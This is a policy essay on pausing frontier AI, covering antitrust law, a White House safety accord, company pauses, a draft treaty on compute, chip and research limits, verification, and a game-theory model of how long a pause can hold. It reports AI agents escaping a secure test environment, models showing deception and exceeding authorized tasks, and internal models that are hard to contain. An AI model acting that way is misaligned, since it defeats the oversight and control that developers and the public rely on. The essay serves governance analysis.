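A legal limit would be the simplest solution. The companies can ask for one together, because the constitutional right to petition the government generally protects joint lobbying from antitrust law. Fortune reports that even the plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. A company can also slow down alone, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.

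### The White House accord

The companies got a pledge rather than a law or a waiver. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

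The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on capabilities or speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" and that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord gives the companies some political protection when they talk to each other about safety, but little protection under antitrust law, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a pledge. A company that works with its competitors on a better audit method is probably safe, but a customer can still sue it if it agrees with them to postpone its next model.

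### What the companies have done since

OpenAI has stopped some work after specific failures. In late September its agents escaped a secure test environment again, and the company paused training for the second time, according to a headline in Fortune. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

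These decisions disadvantaged OpenAI somewhat but did not slow frontier AI development much. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after its chief executive called for slower progress.

The companies' public models are also no longer the best measure of how quickly they are progressing. On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell. It said these models had been hard to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

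On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with more definite commitments. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Parekh reports that the pause will last until the software that detects misuse improves. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though no specific incident prompted the delay. More than 100 technical staff are moving from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved.

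For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety researchers may use it during that time. Amodei wants Congress to turn measures of this kind into law, and his proposals are much stricter than what Anthropic does voluntarily:

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
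| Wait before a new model may help improve its successor | 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Who can block training or release | Government or licensed outside testers | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Required | Invited |
| Can the company drop the measure? | No | Yes, because it describes its steps as experiments |

Parekh also lists risk assessments at the start of training or internal use, and thresholds that would block a more capable model unless its safety had improved to match. These rules would cover models that are never released, over which the EU's powers are in dispute, and would go well beyond California's vetoed SB 1047. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's standard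 of safety "woefully inadequate".

The 14-day wait drew the harshest criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that recursive self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days each time would total 84 days. With Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the total would be 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that he wanted in September. Even that total is a maximum, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

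Anthropic defends its shorter wait as a first small step. A company acting alone has good reason to keep the wait short, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Anthropic could lose its position during a long delay. The delays did not seem to worry investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of the eventual cost.

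A common slowdown would also require a common measure of capability. Researchers often convert pretraining loss, the basis of Pachocki's proposed limits, into perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has when it predicts the next piece of text. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.0. A limit on perplexity would be easy to state but would not capture gains from reinforcement learning. A fixed limit on compute would fail to account for better algorithms, which Kaplan stressed in Anthropic's December 4 essay on measuring capabilities.

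Researchers from competing companies can work together on a better measure with little legal risk. But if the companies then agree among themselves that nobody may train a model above a certain score, they will have made the kind of agreement that the plaintiffs in *Buist* say already exists.

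## Draft treaties to halt frontier development

Antitrust law may keep rival companies from agreeing to limit development, but governments can make such an agreement by treaty, and a treaty can also cover laboratories in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the fullest draft so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. They describe the numbers in the draft's fifteen articles as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

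The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar's bill has a similar definition, and nobody can safely test whether an AI meets either definition. The treaty avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the training.

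### Limits on training

| Training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with a few exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the US state laws. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using these models, since many of the weights are public and can't be recalled, but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make models trained with the same compute more capable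 by the time a treaty takes effect.

Before starting a run in the middle band, a developer must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the data center, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

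### Registering the chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Article V covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Even broken chips would remain covered until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

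The draft sets the number of chips at 16 to match the training limits. At 50% utilization and low numerical precision, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Hardly any private individuals own 16 H100s.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. This is feasible because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, though China is developing its own supply chain. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap total production, which would limit the compute overhang.

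### Why the draft restricts research

If a treaty capped only compute, models would keep improving through better algorithms. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in about four years, or in about two and a half at the more recent estimate of a factor of six. The chip rules would weaken just as fast. At the lower rate, one H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 can do at the start, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

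Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another jump like that could leave the compute ceiling too high to be safe, with little warning.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI
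- methods of training outside monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work, and each country would have to punish violations.

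The paper admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether that rule violates the First Amendment remains unsettled. The government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and would almost certainly end up in court.

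### Two governments in charge

The treaty's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body that would run the inspections. The body's director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council could invite some to its debates.

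This structure reflects who builds frontier AI, and neither government would be likely to accept less control. But it also creates a serious weakness, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus. The United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The rule works well for other countries, but not for the two most able to cheat. Both would still have their own intelligence agencies, and the treaty forbids them to interfere with each other's satellites, but a suspected violation that inspectors cannot investigate could destroy the agreement.

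Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, and that a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The draft would therefore normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Members could have both the chips and the machines under supervision, which gives countries a reason to join.

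If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take "protective actions" against it. Sanctions normally come first. The last resort is sabotage or a military strike on the data center, an idea Yudkowsky defended in 2023. The attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterward. As with inspections, the council could not condemn an attack by one of its members without that member's vote.

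### A path in six stages

The authors do not expect governments to sign any of this soon. They sketch one possible route, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
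3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely, and governments prepare for its effects.
6. The world builds it.

The first two stages would be useful even without the third, because a government that knows what its rival is training is less likely to panic.

### What inspectors can see

The four main things to observe are chips, buildings, electricity and people. Confidence in the first three falls quickly with the size of the cluster. The training times and target dates below come from Scher and colleagues, as do the judgments in the last column:

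| H100-equivalents | Time to train to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1 day | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

The 1,000-chip cluster is the most worrying case in the table. It could exceed the ceiling in less than two weeks, and the paper leaves open whether inspectors would find it. The last row also conflicts with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to consolidate clusters that, by the paper's estimate, will take up to two years to find.

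Sales records show who bought AI chips, and inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as more reliable than searching for secret data centers. But the records have gaps. The treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellites can detect large data centers, their substations and their waste heat. For data centers with fewer than about 10,000 chips, power use is not much help in finding them, and satellite images are less reliable.

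Finding a data center does not show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart think verifying this will be difficult. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict the network connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to run a model but not to train one. Tamper-proof monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive than resident inspectors, but according to the treaty proposal it is two to five years away.

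A secret project would need many engineers, and any of them could reveal it. Perhaps 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and probably hundreds of them are critical to frontier models. The treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Research is the hardest activity to verify because it leaves little visible evidence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines 28 possible verification methods. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best for finding secret projects, while automated code review looks best for monitoring known laboratories. Scher also recommends checking every approved training run for unfamiliar techniques, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research elsewhere. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level.

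Research on clusters too small to be registered under the treaty could still produce important algorithms. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new algorithms in two leading models with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the treaty would register. But many ideas that work at this scale fail in larger models, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

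AI that can do research makes verification even harder. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can replace the human experts who might otherwise report them. The 2025 treaty proposal assumed that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is out of date, since METR's researchers attribute most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's own work. A treaty signed now would also have to control how existing models are used, which the proposal warned would be much more invasive.

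Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they accepted enough physical inspections. Most of the technical methods needed years of development. In 2026, Scher was more guarded about research restrictions, finding reasons for both optimism and pessimism and leaving the question open.

### How long a pause can last

Even with good verification, a country that detects cheating by its rival still needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time shrinks during a pause.

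The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81% of its progress. If both pause and the follower secretly resumes, it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But chip production continues during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating catches up in 8.6 months, and one that waits two years catches up in 5.7.

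Each country compares three outcomes: both pause (worth *C*), both race (*R*), or it breaks out secretly and succeeds (*T*). Breaking out is the most attractive and racing the least, so *T* > *C* > *R*. Monitoring finds a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which a discovery still helps. The cheater therefore escapes with probability e^(−*mw*) and gets *T*. If caught, it faces a race and gets *R*. Cheating does not pay if *m* is at least *ξ*/*w*, where

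*ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)]

is the temptation to cheat. But monitoring costs each country *η* per unit, and no country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. An agreement is possible only if

*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

The left side is the monitoring that deterrence requires, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. As *w* shrinks, the left side grows until no agreement is possible.

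In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1, *T* is 3.2 and *η* is 27. The temptation *ξ* is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and the most monitoring either country will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing *ξ* by this monitoring limit gives the shortest workable response time, 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Agreement possible? |
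|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | No |

In the example, the agreement could last 18.9 months of a three-year pause. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last 31.8 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree. A verified commitment to equal safety research would extend the pause to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable.

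Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of advanced AI. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and research would be open to view. In Gan's basic example, an agreement is possible for 18.9 months, less than a third of Plan A's five-year pause. A pause that began in January 2035 would reach that limit around the end of July 2036. The date is not a forecast, partly because the pause in Gan's example begins at a lower level of AI than Plan A's. But the comparison does show that the plan needs cheaper monitoring, stronger incentives or a slower supply of chips.

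The last of these could keep the response time from shrinking further, because it shrinks only as computing power grows, and the draft treaty lets its council cap chip production. Growth also seems to be slower than Gan assumes, since Epoch AI's recent estimate is a doubling about every nine months. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the basic monitoring cost. China would come closer to matching the leader's computing power if it built up its chip industry during the pause.

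The payoffs are invented, as Gan says. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret breakout would succeed 68% of the time, and a country is deterred only because it would lose so much if caught. Someone who thinks a breakout could kill everyone would want a lower success rate. By the same formula, cutting the rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what either country would pay for.

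Fear of catastrophe can weaken an agreement, too. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

### How a halt would end

None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed defines a goal that would end the treaty once met. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

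The draft treaty has no end date either. It suggests that the halt could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed on how to make superintelligence safe, and a cautious, internationally monitored project was ready to build it. These aims are sensible, but none is precise enough to show when a government must agree that the halt is over.

A test that seems precise can also mislead. Finke describes a company that hired testers to break a model's safeguards. In about 3,000 hours, none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for lifting a halt, the halt would have ended too soon.

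Finke would therefore give a new organization five years to work out the conditions for resuming. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. The notice period is about as long as the fastest frontier data center took to build, so members could respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly started to catch up.

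The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Finke's halt ends unless they agree to extend it, which favors the government most eager to resume development. The draft treaty's halt continues until both the United States and China agree to relax it, so either country can keep it in place. A country could leave the draft treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it for trying to build superintelligence. Because Finke's five-year halt expires by default, a government would find it much easier to accept, but it would offer less protection if safety research takes decades.

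Neither notice period would bind a determined government for long. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### The ozone layer and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, nearly every country joined, and almost all production has ended. As in the draft treaty, members restricted trade with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. Negotiators also built the agreement in steps. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments mainly to research, and the binding limits came two years later.

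Cheating proved hard to hide because anyone could detect it by measuring the air, without inspecting a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members and bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

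No country has withdrawn from either treaty, according to Finke, but that doesn't prove that a treaty works. The Soviet Union didn't need to withdraw because it could break the rules in secret.

A halt to frontier AI would share features with both the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. Large training runs resemble the old chemical industry, with few producers and big, visible plants. AI research is more like biology, where a small laboratory can do forbidden work that looks like legitimate science. Banned chemicals can be detected in the atmosphere, but violations of an AI halt would leave no such public evidence. The chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas a government that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a fair precedent for limits on chips and large data centers, but the research ban faces the problems that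 defeated the Biological Weapons Convention.

Countries may not fully use the inspection powers a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the draft AI treaty copies the idea. Scher notes that no member of the convention has ever demanded one.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have begun to talk about controlling AI, but none has proposed halting it. Heads of AI companies appeared at the United Nations in September 2026, the same month Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed global control of AI.

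Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks included this commitment.

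The incident channel belongs to the second stage of the proposed path to a treaty, but the two countries have not completed the first. They have no joint declaration with precise commitments, do not announce training runs to each other, and have agreed on nothing that an inspector could check.

Chinese officials have been speaking more openly about losing control of AI. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.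 These statements weaken the claim that China would never discuss limits, but the essay does not commit the government to anything, and domestic safety standards would slow Chinese laboratories only if the standards were strict.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries can spread good practice, but it cannot bring about a pause.

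Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The framework would not itself stop anyone from training the next model. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the Vienna Convention, which negotiators considered fast. At METR's current rate, models' time horizons will have grown about tenfold by Guterres's deadline.
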